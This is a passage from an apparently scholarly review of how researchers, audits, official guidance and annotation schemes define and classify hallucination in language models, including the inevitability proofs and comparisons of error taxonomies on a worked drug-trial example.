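The model can mislabel an item in two ways. It can accept an error by giving it a fairly high probability, in which case it will sometimes write that error. Or it can reject a valid response by giving it too little probability. Because probabilities add up to one, the probability that valid responses lose must go elsewhere, mostly to errors. Both kinds of mislabelling therefore lead to errors in the text the model writes. The factor of two appears because each half of the test contributes only half of the labelling score.

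The two subtracted terms cover the exceptions. The ratio allows for probability spread thinly over many valid responses. It is tiny for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often real text and the model's own text land above the threshold.

If a model mislabels 30% of birthday claims and δ is 2%, it must write a wrong birthday at least 57% of the time (twice 30%, minus about 0.5%, minus 2%). A related theorem links errors to rare facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

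A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates its training text poorly and has a large δ. The paper argues that δ is normally small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If δ were large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve the imitation, and training would already have made that change.

The proof doesn't require the errors to come from missing knowledge. The paper's clearest illustration is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart, and it will be wrong at least half the time however much text it was trained on. It fails because it can't use the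 pronoun at the start of the sentence, which is closer to a reasoning failure than to a missing fact.

The proof also covers models that write out a chain of reasoning first, because it doesn't depend on how a model composes its response. But later stages of training, which reward good answers instead of imitation, can make δ large, and the formula then guarantees little or nothing. The paper attributes the errors that survive those stages mainly to benchmarks that reward guessing.

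The theorem doesn't determine whether overgeneralizations and bad inferences are hallucinations, because someone has to sort responses into valid and erroneous before applying it. It also has no "unknown" category, so D must be classed as valid or erroneous even if nobody has tested the drug beyond the one clinic.

The table shows how the disputed outputs fare, with the trial sentence as the source.

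| Output | Entailment | Reference world | Valid or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: reversed comparison | Hallucination | Hallucination | Error |
| D: "relieves asthma" | Hallucination, unless read very weakly | Unknown, unless the evaluator reads it as a finding of the trial | Depends on whether the general claim is true |
| E: 25% from an old report | Hallucination, but passes against the old report | Depends on which document the policy prefers | Error |
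| F: "so about 14 were cured" | Hallucination | Unknown, unless the evaluator counts "so" as a claim | Error, if 14 patients were not in fact cured |

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination even more broadly. It assumes a function that gives the one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to that function if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

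Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one column and all the prompts in a row, and fill in what each model answers. With three models and made-up answers, the table might look like this:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **red** | blue | red |
| Model 2 | blue | **blue** | red |
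| Model 3 | red | red | **red** |
| Correct answer | blue | red | blue |

Each entry in the bottom row differs from the diagonal entry in the same column, so model 1 is wrong on prompt 1, model 2 on prompt 2, and so on down an endless list. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues let the correct answer to each prompt differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 2 is then wrong on prompt 2 and every later prompt.

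The proof is mathematically sound, but in it "correct" means only "different from what the model wrote". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which gives a similar proof, calls its version of the correct function a "nemesis" function. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that the argument presumes a standard of truth definable outside the set of models. The proof doesn't show that the facts of medicine or history form such a function.

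Xu and colleagues also name more natural problems that they consider prone to hallucination. One is listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters, which takes more time than any existing model has as the strings get longer. Another is deciding whether one formula of first-order logic entails another, which no program can do in every case. This means the entailment test for hallucination is also on the list, at least in its general form. A model that fails at these problems has run into a limit on computation rather than invented a fact or misread a source. The failure counts as hallucination only because their definition includes every departure from the correct output.

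In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) accepts the theorems but rejects the definition for three reasons. First, some errors are not hallucinations, and in an adversarial world a model can always be wrong. Second, real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a model could in theory learn them all. Third, most questions have many acceptable answers, sometimes including "I don't know".

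The point about length is right in principle but of little practical use, because there are far more possible prompts of even a few hundred characters than examples in any dataset. On multiple answers, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replace the single correct output with a set of acceptable ones and still prove that every model fails on infinitely many inputs. The proof would fail if "I don't know" were always acceptable, because a model could then say nothing else and never be wrong. The result therefore depends on treating at least some abstentions as hallucinations.

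Xu and colleagues write that a model which never answers will never hallucinate. Under their formal definition, however, a refusal counts as a hallucination because it differs from the correct output. They also state that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that get help from a search engine or a database, so it doesn't cover retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems.

Suzuki and colleagues also object that, even under the broad definition, a model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still almost never fail in practice. For example, it might fail only on prompts longer than a billion characters, of which there are infinitely many, but which no user would type. They prove that enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. They conclude that when a real system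 hallucinates often, its data or algorithm is at fault.

Bowen Xu thinks this works only as long as the future resembles the training data. He proposes a cause definition that covers false memorization, in which a model contradicts something it was trained on, and false generalization, in which it wrongly extends past experience to a new case. He excludes outdated knowledge, such as naming a former capital of China as the present one, and would probably exclude output E for the same reason. His definition makes hallucination inevitable for a different reason. He argues that any system that learns from experience will sometimes extrapolate wrongly, because no amount of past experience guarantees what will happen in the next case. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning until the day it is slaughtered. He doesn't think abstaining solves the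 problem, because a model that refuses every question it hasn't seen before is no better than a database.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* disputes claims that hallucination is inevitable, and concludes that this is true only of base models, which have had only pretraining. A system that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it could still report the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8.

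Such a system isn't much use. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) works out the limit for systems that are allowed to abstain. The paper defines a hallucination as a wrong definite answer to a yes-or-no question, so abstentions don't count. A system can then always avoid hallucinating by abstaining, and the remaining problem is how many questions it can answer without hallucinating.

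In some subjects, any program that always finishes must either get some settled question wrong or abstain on one. An example is a formal theory of arithmetic to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. The theory settles some statements, by proving or refuting them, and leaves the rest undecided. No program that always finishes can say "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, even if it is free to abstain on the rest. Its "yes" answers would give a computable way to separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have shown that none exists.

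The limit does not apply to simpler theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. This theory is decidable, so a program can in principle answer every question about it correctly. Xu and colleagues still list it among their hallucination-prone problems, because the time needed grows faster than exponentially. A model that ran out of time on such a question and said so would be hallucinating under a literal reading of their definition, but abstaining under Imamura's.

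## What papers, researchers and official bodies say they mean

Few papers on hallucination use a formal definition, and many don't state any definition. Three groups of researchers have read large numbers of papers to see how authors use the word, and two also ran surveys. Their work shows how much people disagree and whether they follow their own advice, but not which definition is best, since authors may favor one only because it is easy to score.

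### Definitions in published papers

Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for papers released up to April 19, 2024. They found 164 and removed those that barely dealt with hallucination, which left 103. Only 44 of the 103 (43%) define the term.

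A missing definition matters most when a paper reports a hallucination rate. Of the 103 papers, 87 measure hallucination and 16 don't. Since 59 of the papers give no definition, at least 43 measure hallucination without defining it.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe the existing definitions as combinations of eight attributes. Three concern style: fluency, plausibility and confidence. The other five are that the text contradicts its source, can't be verified from its source, is false about the world, departs from the prompt or context, or makes no sense. They found 31 different frameworks, and the definitions they quote include these:

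- "false information not supported by the input"
- "exceedingly confident, yet erroneous, assertions"
- "plausible-sounding but unfaithful or nonsensical information"

These definitions give different results for the asthma example. Output G, the remark that asthma is a disease of the airways, is true, so the first two definitions exclude it, but the third may include it because the trial sentence doesn't mention airways. If the model had hedged output B by writing that symptoms "may have fallen by 38%", the first definition would still include it, but the second would not.

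The figure of 31 probably overstates the disagreement. Two definitions can count as different frameworks just because only one of them mentions fluency, but nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so the two will usually apply to the same outputs. The audit also describes one of its attributes, plausibility, as the degree to which a text appears incorrect or unbelievable, which is roughly the opposite of "plausible-sounding". Neither problem affects the finding that most papers give no definition.

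None of the eight attributes specifically covers a claim that is too broad for its evidence, or a bad step from evidence to conclusion. The nearest is "nonsensical", which includes a lack of logical meaning, but output F ("so about 14 of the 80 were cured") makes sense to any reader, even though the inference is bad. We therefore can't tell from the audit how many papers would count D or F as hallucinations.

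Definitions of hallucination vary partly by task. Translation papers mostly define it as content that can't be verified from the source. Definitions in summarization papers also cover contradictions of the source, and those in papers on conversational systems also consider facts about the world.

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched more widely, using fourteen databases, including several medical ones, and covering January 2013 to October 2023. From 3,753 records they collected 333 that define AI hallucination or rely on another paper's definition. Since they kept only these, their collection shows how definitions vary but not how often authors provide one. It is also incomplete, because they narrowed a Google Scholar search from about 17,000 records to 89 by requiring exact phrases.

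More than half of the 333 papers concern academia or health. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions from outside computer science that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Much of the variety in definitions is therefore recent and comes from people who encountered the problem while using chatbots.

The definitions in the collection range from narrow to very broad. A 2022 definition describes factual errors in which the model names something that does not appear in the source. It would not cover outputs C, D and F, because they mention only the drug, the placebo, the patients and their symptoms. A 2021 definition covers any content that a reader can't directly infer from the source, which includes all three outputs.

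Not every entry that Maleki and colleagues collected was offered as a definition of hallucination. The earliest, from 2017, describes translations that are fluent but unrelated to the input, and Maleki and colleagues say only that this "is interpreted as a form of hallucination". They also had ChatGPT 3.5 extract the key points of the definitions in each field. Those summaries all sound much alike, and the definitions are better evidence.

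Maleki and colleagues' list of alternative terms includes "hasty generalizations", meaning claims that are too strong for the limited data behind them, as in output D. The same entry covers inferences that don't follow from their premises, as in output F. They consider "hasty generalization" a viable replacement for "hallucination", along with "fabrication" and "stochastic parroting" (repeating patterns from the training data without understanding), and think it begins to separate stated facts from inferences.

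Both sides of the dispute can cite the proposal to replace "hallucination" with "hasty generalization" in some cases. It implies that people already apply "hallucination" to overgeneralizations, but also that these errors deserve a name of their own.

In the most recent audit, Kim and colleagues assigned each of 91 text-based papers to one of four definitions of hallucination. The papers had "hallucination" in the title and came from five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2021 and 2025.

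| Definition | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, whatever the model's confidence | 36 | 40% |
| Confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to its source or context | 19 | 21% |
| Output that is logically inconsistent within one response | 4 | 4% |

There was no label for papers that don't define hallucination. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found many such papers, so some of these labels are probably inferences from what a paper measured.

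At least one of the audit's labels is doubtful, so the shares in the table are best treated as approximate. The audit lists *HalluLens*, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, under "any factual error", but they don't count a false answer as a hallucination if it agrees with outdated training data.

All four categories describe outputs, so the audit doesn't show how many papers define hallucination by its cause. It also leaves some of those papers out because it covers only five conferences. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, published their work on confabulations in *Nature*.

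The audit shows that a paper's definition often has little effect on its method. Kim and colleagues list how each paper handles uncertainty, which can be compared with its definition. Of the 32 papers that define hallucination as confident or plausible error, 15 treat it as distinct from uncertainty or at least acknowledge a difference, seven use signs of uncertainty as a proxy for hallucination, and ten treat all incorrect outputs alike.

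The seven papers may still be consistent, because a detector can use a model's uncertainty as a clue to hallucination even if the two are different things. The ten are harder to defend, because a paper that defines hallucination as confident error and then counts every error doesn't measure what it defined.

### What researchers say when asked

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed people in the field. They recruited through email, direct messages and social media, and contacted people at 15 universities chosen at random from a ranking of the top 100 in the United States. They received 171 usable responses, about three quarters of them from academics. Fifty-one of the respondents were researchers from outside AI.

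Respondents defined hallucination in their own words, and the answers fell into 12 frameworks. Most concerned factual accuracy or faithfulness to the input. The researchers from outside AI also often meant false content, but some of their definitions included biased or incomplete answers. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude both, so when a specialist reports a hallucination rate to a general audience, it may cover less than that audience expects.

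The survey also asked whether people would prefer another term. About 54% either preferred "hallucination" or offered no alternative, a figure that includes people who skipped the question. Of the remaining responses, 40% named "fabrication", or about 18% of everyone surveyed. Kim and colleagues cite the survey as finding that 40.46% of researchers prefer "fabrication", more than double the actual share.

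Even 18% may be too high, because the question gave "fabrications" and "confabulations" as examples. Some respondents offered their own terms, including "overconfidence" and "hyper-generalization". "Hyper-generalization" would suit output D much better than "fabrication" does.

Kim and colleagues surveyed only 24 people, all first authors on hallucination papers, and collected the answers before explaining their own hypotheses. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so.

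The gap is striking, but the survey is small. If the 24 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the second figure would run from about 5% to 37%. Kim and colleagues don't report how they recruited the authors or how many declined, and authors who care about definitions may have been more willing to reply. "Uncertainty" also covered both a model's statement that it isn't sure and a researcher's numerical estimate of how unsure the model is. An author might separate hallucination from such statements but use the estimates to detect it.

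The same authors chose which dimensions matter most for categorizing hallucinations. Nineteen chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 chose whether the error comes from the training data or arises while the model is answering. At most four chose the type of task or the kind of input.

This is weaker support for cause definitions than it looks, because the question was about how to sort hallucinations, not which errors count as hallucinations. Someone can count every confident falsehood as a hallucination and still want to sort them by cause, as Kim and colleagues do. Asking whether a model hallucinates when it has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them would do more to settle the matter, but neither group reports asking this.

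### Definitions in official guidance and applied research

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation". The 2024 generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* defines this as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also includes outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, or that contradict what the model wrote earlier. The guidance is voluntary. NIST is revising the main framework, but its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still lists the volume.

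NIST uses "confabulation" in a third sense. Farquhar and colleagues require the answer to be arbitrary, and Kim and colleagues require the error to persist, but NIST requires neither. NIST mentions in a footnote the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" doesn't really avoid this problem, because it too has connections to mental illness, as Maleki and colleagues point out.

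NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work, because they imitate the statistical patterns of their training data and can produce inaccurate text in the process. But its definition is still an outcome definition, because an evaluator can call an error a confabulation without showing that this process caused it. The definition also requires confidence, so its main clause would not cover a false statement that the model properly hedged.

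Some definitions in health research are broader still. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* quotes one that covers "incorrect or misleading medical information" that could harm patients or distort decisions about their care. The paper interprets "misleading" as including biased conclusions and reasoning errors. The definition requires potential harm, so it would presumably exclude output G, since nobody's treatment depends on it.

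A review of medical uses, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, also counts unsupported treatment recommendations and answers that don't fit the patient's circumstances. It cites a study by Kim and colleagues (not the Kim group that audited conference papers) in which more than 64% of the hallucinations identified were associated with limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The review advises caution about the figure because it comes from one study and one dataset. The figure also depends on the definition of hallucination, since anyone who treats reasoning failures as a separate problem wouldn't count most of these errors.

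At least one health study separates hallucinations from reasoning errors. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* sorts a model's errors into six classes, including "factual fabrication/hallucination" and "higher-order reasoning inaccuracies". The latter are logical or interpretive errors that the model makes despite accurate source information. Output F fits that description almost perfectly.

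However, the same study defines hallucinations as "fabricated or unsupported outputs" that reviewers can't verify in the source material. The claim that 14 patients were cured is unsupported, so F is both a hallucination by that definition and a reasoning error. When reviewers were unsure whether an output was a hallucination, the first author decided. This is reasonable, but another team applying the same rules could get a different count.

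*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) includes bad reasoning in a questionnaire for chatbot users. It defines hallucination as fluent output that is "factually incorrect, weakly grounded, internally incoherent, or misleading". Users rate a system on factual accuracy, sources, logical coherence, deceptive presentation and response to correction.

In a trial by Müller and colleagues, 193 people completed 386 evaluations after sessions designed to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to +1, where higher is better, they rated factual accuracy at 0.34, the ability to check sources at 0.18 and freedom from deceptive presentation at 0.09. They were therefore less troubled by false statements than by how the system presented its answers and whether they could check them. This fits the argument for including misleading content in the definition, but it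 doesn't show that users would call such content hallucination. The researchers chose the five dimensions that users rated, and they state that the scale measures perceived reliability, not hallucination.

The table applies these definitions to the three disputed kinds of error. Output E is the 25% figure the model copied from an outdated report, F is the bad inference about cures, and D is the claim that "Drug X relieves asthma".

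| Definition | Faulty retrieval (E) | Faulty inference (F) | Overgeneralization (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Included | Included if the conclusion is false | Included if the broad claim is false or counts as diverging from the input |
| Müller and colleagues | Included | Included | Included as weakly grounded or misleading |
| Medical definition quoted in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* | Included if it could affect care | Included if it could affect care | Included as misleading, if it could affect care |
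| *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* | Excluded if the outdated report is one of the sources | Fits both hallucination and reasoning error | Unclear: unsupported, but also a misinterpretation of the source |

Overgeneralization is the error whose classification depends most on a definition's exact wording. A definition that uses "misleading" or "weakly grounded" covers D even if the drug later turns out to help everyone with asthma. One that uses "false" covers D only if the drug doesn't help everyone with asthma, so the evaluator has to find out whether it works outside the group that the trial tested.

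Researchers at companies that build language models also disagree about whether outdated answers are hallucinations. An outdated answer that is now false is a hallucination under the definition in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, most of whose authors work at OpenAI. It is not always one under the definition used by Bang and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta. The same model giving the same answers could therefore have a higher hallucination rate under the first definition.

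## Where annotation schemes put relation errors and logical errors

People who label text for hallucinations have to assign every error to a category, even if their definition of hallucination is vague. They usually can't see how the model produced the text, so most of their categories describe what is wrong with a sentence. Some category names, such as "wrong reasoning", sound like causes. Different schemes can also put the same error in quite different categories.

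### The summarization typology

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, drew up a typology for news summaries that later schemes borrowed from. It draws on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that breaks a statement into a predicate (often a verb), the participants that the predicate connects, and circumstances such as time and place. Their sample text reports that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. Four of their seven categories matter here:

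- A relation error gets the predicate wrong: "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019."
- An entity error gets a participant wrong, for example by naming the COVID-19 vaccine instead.
- A circumstance error gets the time, place or manner wrong, for example by dating the approval to 2014.
- A discourse link error connects statements wrongly, for example by putting the human trials before the sequencing of the virus's DNA.

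The other three cover unclear pronouns, unintelligible grammar and information that isn't in the article.

"Relation error" has a narrow meaning in Pagnoni and colleagues' scheme. Output C, "Placebo reduced symptoms compared with drug X", uses the right verb but swaps the drug and the placebo, which they class as an entity error. They would usually class a reversed cause and effect as a discourse link error. Myakala would call the reversed cause and effect a relation error, and probably the swap too, so a count of "relation errors" under one scheme can exclude most of those counted under the other.

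None of the seven categories is about reasoning. An annotator could mark output F ("Symptoms fell by 18%, so about 14 of the 80 were cured") as a discourse link error, because of the word "so", or as information that isn't in the article, because the source gives no number of cures. With either label, the annotator can record what is wrong without judging how the model made the error.

The length of the text also affects which errors annotators can find. Pagnoni and colleagues labelled summaries from two news datasets. In one, the summaries were single sentences, so they had no links between sentences to get wrong and contained no discourse errors. In the other, unclear references and wrong links between statements made up a larger share of the errors for the two most advanced systems than for the older ones. The advanced systems had improved mainly on errors within a single statement.

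### Relation errors in answers without a source

Chatbots often answer without a source article to check against, so later taxonomies needed a category for errors about the world. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, first released in 2023, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) divide hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. They put relation errors under factuality, using the example of the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved on existing designs. They also put overclaims under factuality, as a kind of fabrication.

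Huang and colleagues put logical inconsistency under faithfulness, which they take to include an output's agreement with itself. In their example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 gets 2x = 8 correctly, but then divides by 2 and writes x = 3 instead of x = 4.

This arrangement has odd results for two of the outputs. If the user supplies a source, a wrong relation becomes a "context inconsistency" and moves from factuality to faithfulness. Output C would therefore not be a relation error if the trial sentence was in the prompt. Output F doesn't fit logical inconsistency, because Huang and colleagues define that as internal contradiction. Its two claims are compatible, since symptoms could fall by 18% and 14 people could also be cured, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

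Huang and colleagues' survey also lists "reasoning failure" in its chapter on causes. A model may have every fact it needs and still fail to combine them, or it may have learned that A is B and be unable to infer that B is A. The survey therefore treats bad reasoning as one cause of hallucination, so an error can be both a reasoning failure and a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues could accept all this and still object to using one name for unsupported claims and reasoning errors.

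*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers only factuality and extends relation errors to include wrong comparisons of quantities and dates. One model answer wrongly stated that "calcium is more than oxygen" among the elements of the human body, and another wrongly put Aaron Gillespie's birth before Nathan Leone's. The paper's other error types are wrong entities, incomplete lists, outdated facts, overclaims and unverifiable statements. It has no type for bad reasoning, although working out which of two people was born first seems to require reasoning.

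### Is "calcium is more than oxygen" a reasoning failure?

The claim is false, since oxygen makes up about 65% of the body's mass and calcium about 1.5%. It names two real elements but states the wrong relation between them, so it counts as a relation error for Li and colleagues.

Whether it is also a reasoning failure depends on how the model produced it, and there are at least three possibilities:

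- The model had the right amounts and compared them wrongly. This is a reasoning failure.
- The model had a wrong amount for one element, perhaps because it associates the body with calcium in bones, and compared the amounts correctly. The reasoning was sound but a fact was wrong.
- The model never used any amounts and wrote a sentence that resembled others in its training data. Calling this a failure of reasoning is a stretch, because there may have been no reasoning to fail.

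An annotator could tell these apart more easily if the answer gave figures. "Oxygen is 65% and calcium 1.5%, so calcium is more than oxygen" would be visibly faulty reasoning, while "Calcium is 70% and oxygen 20%, so calcium is more than oxygen" would be a valid comparison of wrong figures. The actual answer lists hydrogen, oxygen, calcium, iron and potassium and makes the comparison without giving any amounts, so an annotator can't tell from the text which error it contains.

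Someone with access to the model could ask it for each amount separately, several times, as in Simhi and colleagues' experiments. If the answers were consistently correct, that would suggest the comparison was faulty, though it wouldn't prove that the model used those amounts when it wrote the sentence.

The claim is a relation error and may also be a reasoning failure, but an annotator who sees only the sentence has to guess whether the second label applies.

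### A benchmark that counts relation errors but excludes reasoning errors

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) try to separate relation errors from logical errors. They define hallucinations as factual errors or unverified statements, judged against web documents, and name Pagnoni and colleagues' typology as one inspiration. Relation errors are one of their six types of hallucination. A one-sentence footnote excludes errors in "common sense, numerical, or logical reasoning" from the paper's scope.

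The calcium claim falls under both rules. Changing "more" to "less" would correct it, and Mishra and colleagues say that a relation error often involves a wrong verb, preposition or adjective. But comparing two quantities is also numerical reasoning. Under the printed instructions, annotators pick a type for any error they identify. Those instructions omit the exclusion, so an annotator who found this claim would probably have marked it as a relation error.

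Mishra and colleagues also complain that surveys, including an early version of the one by Huang and colleagues, stretch "hallucination" to cover errors that nobody can trace to a specific span of text. This objection is fair for a category such as ignoring the user's instructions, but it is a weaker reason to leave out bad inferences, since an annotator can easily underline a conclusion such as "so about 14 of the 80 were cured".

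Their benchmark tested models from 2023, so its figures are weak evidence about current systems, but it is still useful for showing how much each type of error contributed to a total. They collected 200 questions and instructions, 50 from each of four sources. They wrote one of the four sets themselves to require more reasoning and knowledge, which is in tension with the footnote. ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each answered all 200. Twenty students labelled the 600 answers after a 45-minute training session, and two students labelled each answer. At least one hallucination appeared in 59.8% of ChatGPT's answers, 64.9% of the larger Llama model's and 70.2% of the smaller one's.

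The errors in ChatGPT's answers broke down as follows:

| Type | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A wrong birth date for the footballer Lionel Messi | 42.7% |
| Relation | Messi "acquired" the club PSG (it acquired him) | 4.7% |
| Contradictory sentence | Messi was never captain of Argentina | 18.9% |
| Invented | Messi's famous "airplane kick" | 14.2% |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | 9.9% |
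| Unverifiable | Messi enjoys singing for his family | 9.6% |

#### Which exclusion changes the total more?

Of 1,000 ChatGPT errors, a definition of hallucination that excludes relation errors as bad reasoning would remove 47. A definition that includes only false statements would remove about four times as many, because 195 of the errors are subjective or unverifiable. The proportions are similar for the other two models.

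| Errors left out of 1,000 | ChatGPT | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removing relation errors | 953 | 966 | 972 |
| After removing subjective and unverifiable statements | 805 | 851 | 879 |

On these figures, the total depends more on whether hallucination means "false" or "unsupported" than on whether relation errors count. Researchers can make the first choice without pointing it out. Li and colleagues list unverifiable statements as a type of hallucination, but their hallucination rates include only statements that GPT-4, their automatic checker, labels false, not those it labels "unknown".

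An appendix to Mishra and colleagues' paper gives a different breakdown for their annotated data, without explaining the difference. In that breakdown, relation errors are 2% of the total, subjective statements 20.2% and unverifiable statements 40.3%. Excluding subjective and unverifiable statements still removes more errors than excluding relation errors, but the gap is much wider, at 60.5% against 2%. The ratio of four to one is therefore a rough guide at best.

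The result also depends on the "contradictory sentence" class, which covers false statements that an annotator can't correct by changing a phrase. Some statements in it are arguably relation errors. For example, "Messi was never captain" gets the relation between Messi and the captaincy wrong, and replacing "never" with "once" would fix it. The two exclusions would remove equal numbers if 78% of ChatGPT's contradictory sentences were relation errors, or 47% of the larger Llama model's.

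The calculation covers only errors that the students labelled, so it can't show how many more hallucinations Mishra and colleagues would have counted if they had included bad reasoning from the start.

### Newer taxonomies

Few later schemes follow Mishra and colleagues in leaving out reasoning errors. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compare the labels in many hallucination benchmarks and find that several, including TofuEval, FELM and DiaHalu, have reasoning errors among their types. They also find that classes with similar names don't match one to one, because what a class contains depends on the task, the evidence and the annotation rules.

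*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of models for detecting hallucinations, drops the relation class. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who proved that hallucination is inevitable.) *HAD* divides contradictions of known facts by how many facts are involved. A "factual recall error" gets one fact wrong, and that fact can be a relationship. A "factual inference error" involves several facts, and the category includes confused time periods, missing conditions, and reversed cause and effect. *HAD* puts "flawed reasoning" within an answer under faithfulness, together with self-contradiction.

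Xu and colleagues made their examples by having GPT-4o insert an error of a chosen type into correct answers. GPT-4o therefore wrote the "inference errors" on request rather than making them through faulty inference, so the class describes only how the errors look.

Tests of the detector also suggest that inference errors are not purely failures of logic. The 14-billion-parameter HAD model had an F1 score of 26.9 on inference errors and 35.9 on recall errors, often confusing the two or missing the error entirely. F1 combines the share of errors a detector finds with how often its labels are right, and a perfect score is 100. Adding passages from Wikipedia raised the model's score on inference errors to 52.2 but barely changed its score on recall errors. Looking up facts shouldn't help this much with purely logical errors. However, the test contained only 54 inference errors, so the size of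 the gain is uncertain.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) bases its taxonomy on errors that a model made on its own. Experts in Islamic studies, history, science and geography wrote 4,000 questions in Arabic, and one Arabic-centred model answered them. The taxonomy has 22 types of error in five groups. Wrong causes and wrong orders of events fall under "wrong factual value". The "wrong reasoning" group includes conclusions that don't follow and answers that state the opposite of the right one.

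This scheme therefore treats a reversed cause as a factual error, while a reversed comparison appears to count as a reasoning error. The reason for the distinction is unclear, since a model can get a cause wrong by reasoning badly, and it can write the opposite of a fact because it never learned the fact.

"Wrong reasoning" accounts for only 1.1% of the errors in Bekhouche and colleagues' data, compared with 58.9% for wrong factual values. The 1.1% figure may understate how often the model reasoned badly, because most of the questions ask for facts. If a bad inference led to a wrong date or place, the annotators would have seen a wrong date or place.

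The table applies these schemes to outputs C and F. The schemes by Li and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues are designed for answers without a source, so for those two the trial sentence serves as the known facts.

| Scheme | C: reversed comparison | F: "so about 14 were cured" |
|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Entity error | Discourse link error, or not in the article |
| Huang and colleagues | Context inconsistency (relation error if there is no source) | No clear place, since it doesn't contradict itself |
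| Li and colleagues | Relation error | Unverifiable |
| Mishra and colleagues | Relation error | Out of scope as reasoning, or unverifiable |
| Xu and colleagues (HAD) | Contradiction with the input | Flawed reasoning, or baseless information |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | Wrong reasoning (states the opposite) | Wrong reasoning (invalid inference) |

Every scheme except Mishra and colleagues' counts both outputs as hallucinations in some form, as long as the annotator finds a class for F. The schemes differ much more in the type they assign, and a yes-or-no label hides that difference. *SHAM-Bench*, for example, reuses 266 of Mishra and colleagues' labelled answers but keeps only the position of each error, so a wrong relation and an invented fact look the same in its data.

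### How far annotators agree

Annotators also find it easier to agree that something is wrong than to agree on the kind of error. Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowd workers, who had passed a qualification test, judge each of 4,942 sentences. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual, and 0.39 for the type of error in sentences that all three workers judged not factual.

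In Mishra and colleagues' benchmark, the two student annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on its exact type. The paper mentions kappa but reports percentages, and it isn't clear whether these are corrected for chance agreement.

That can make a great difference for rare errors. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AI agents that carried out industrial maintenance tasks, such as looking for faults in a chiller's sensor data, and recorded their thoughts, actions and results. A human reviewer and a language model judge each labelled 225 records without seeing the other's labels. One of the five types, "logical" hallucination, covers conclusions that don't follow from their premises, even when the premises are right.

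The human reviewer and the judge agreed about logical hallucinations in 202 of the 225 records (90%), but in 198 of those, neither had found one. Both found a logical hallucination in four records, only the judge did in six, and only the reviewer did in 17. Kappa was 0.211 for logical hallucinations and 0.595 for factual ones.

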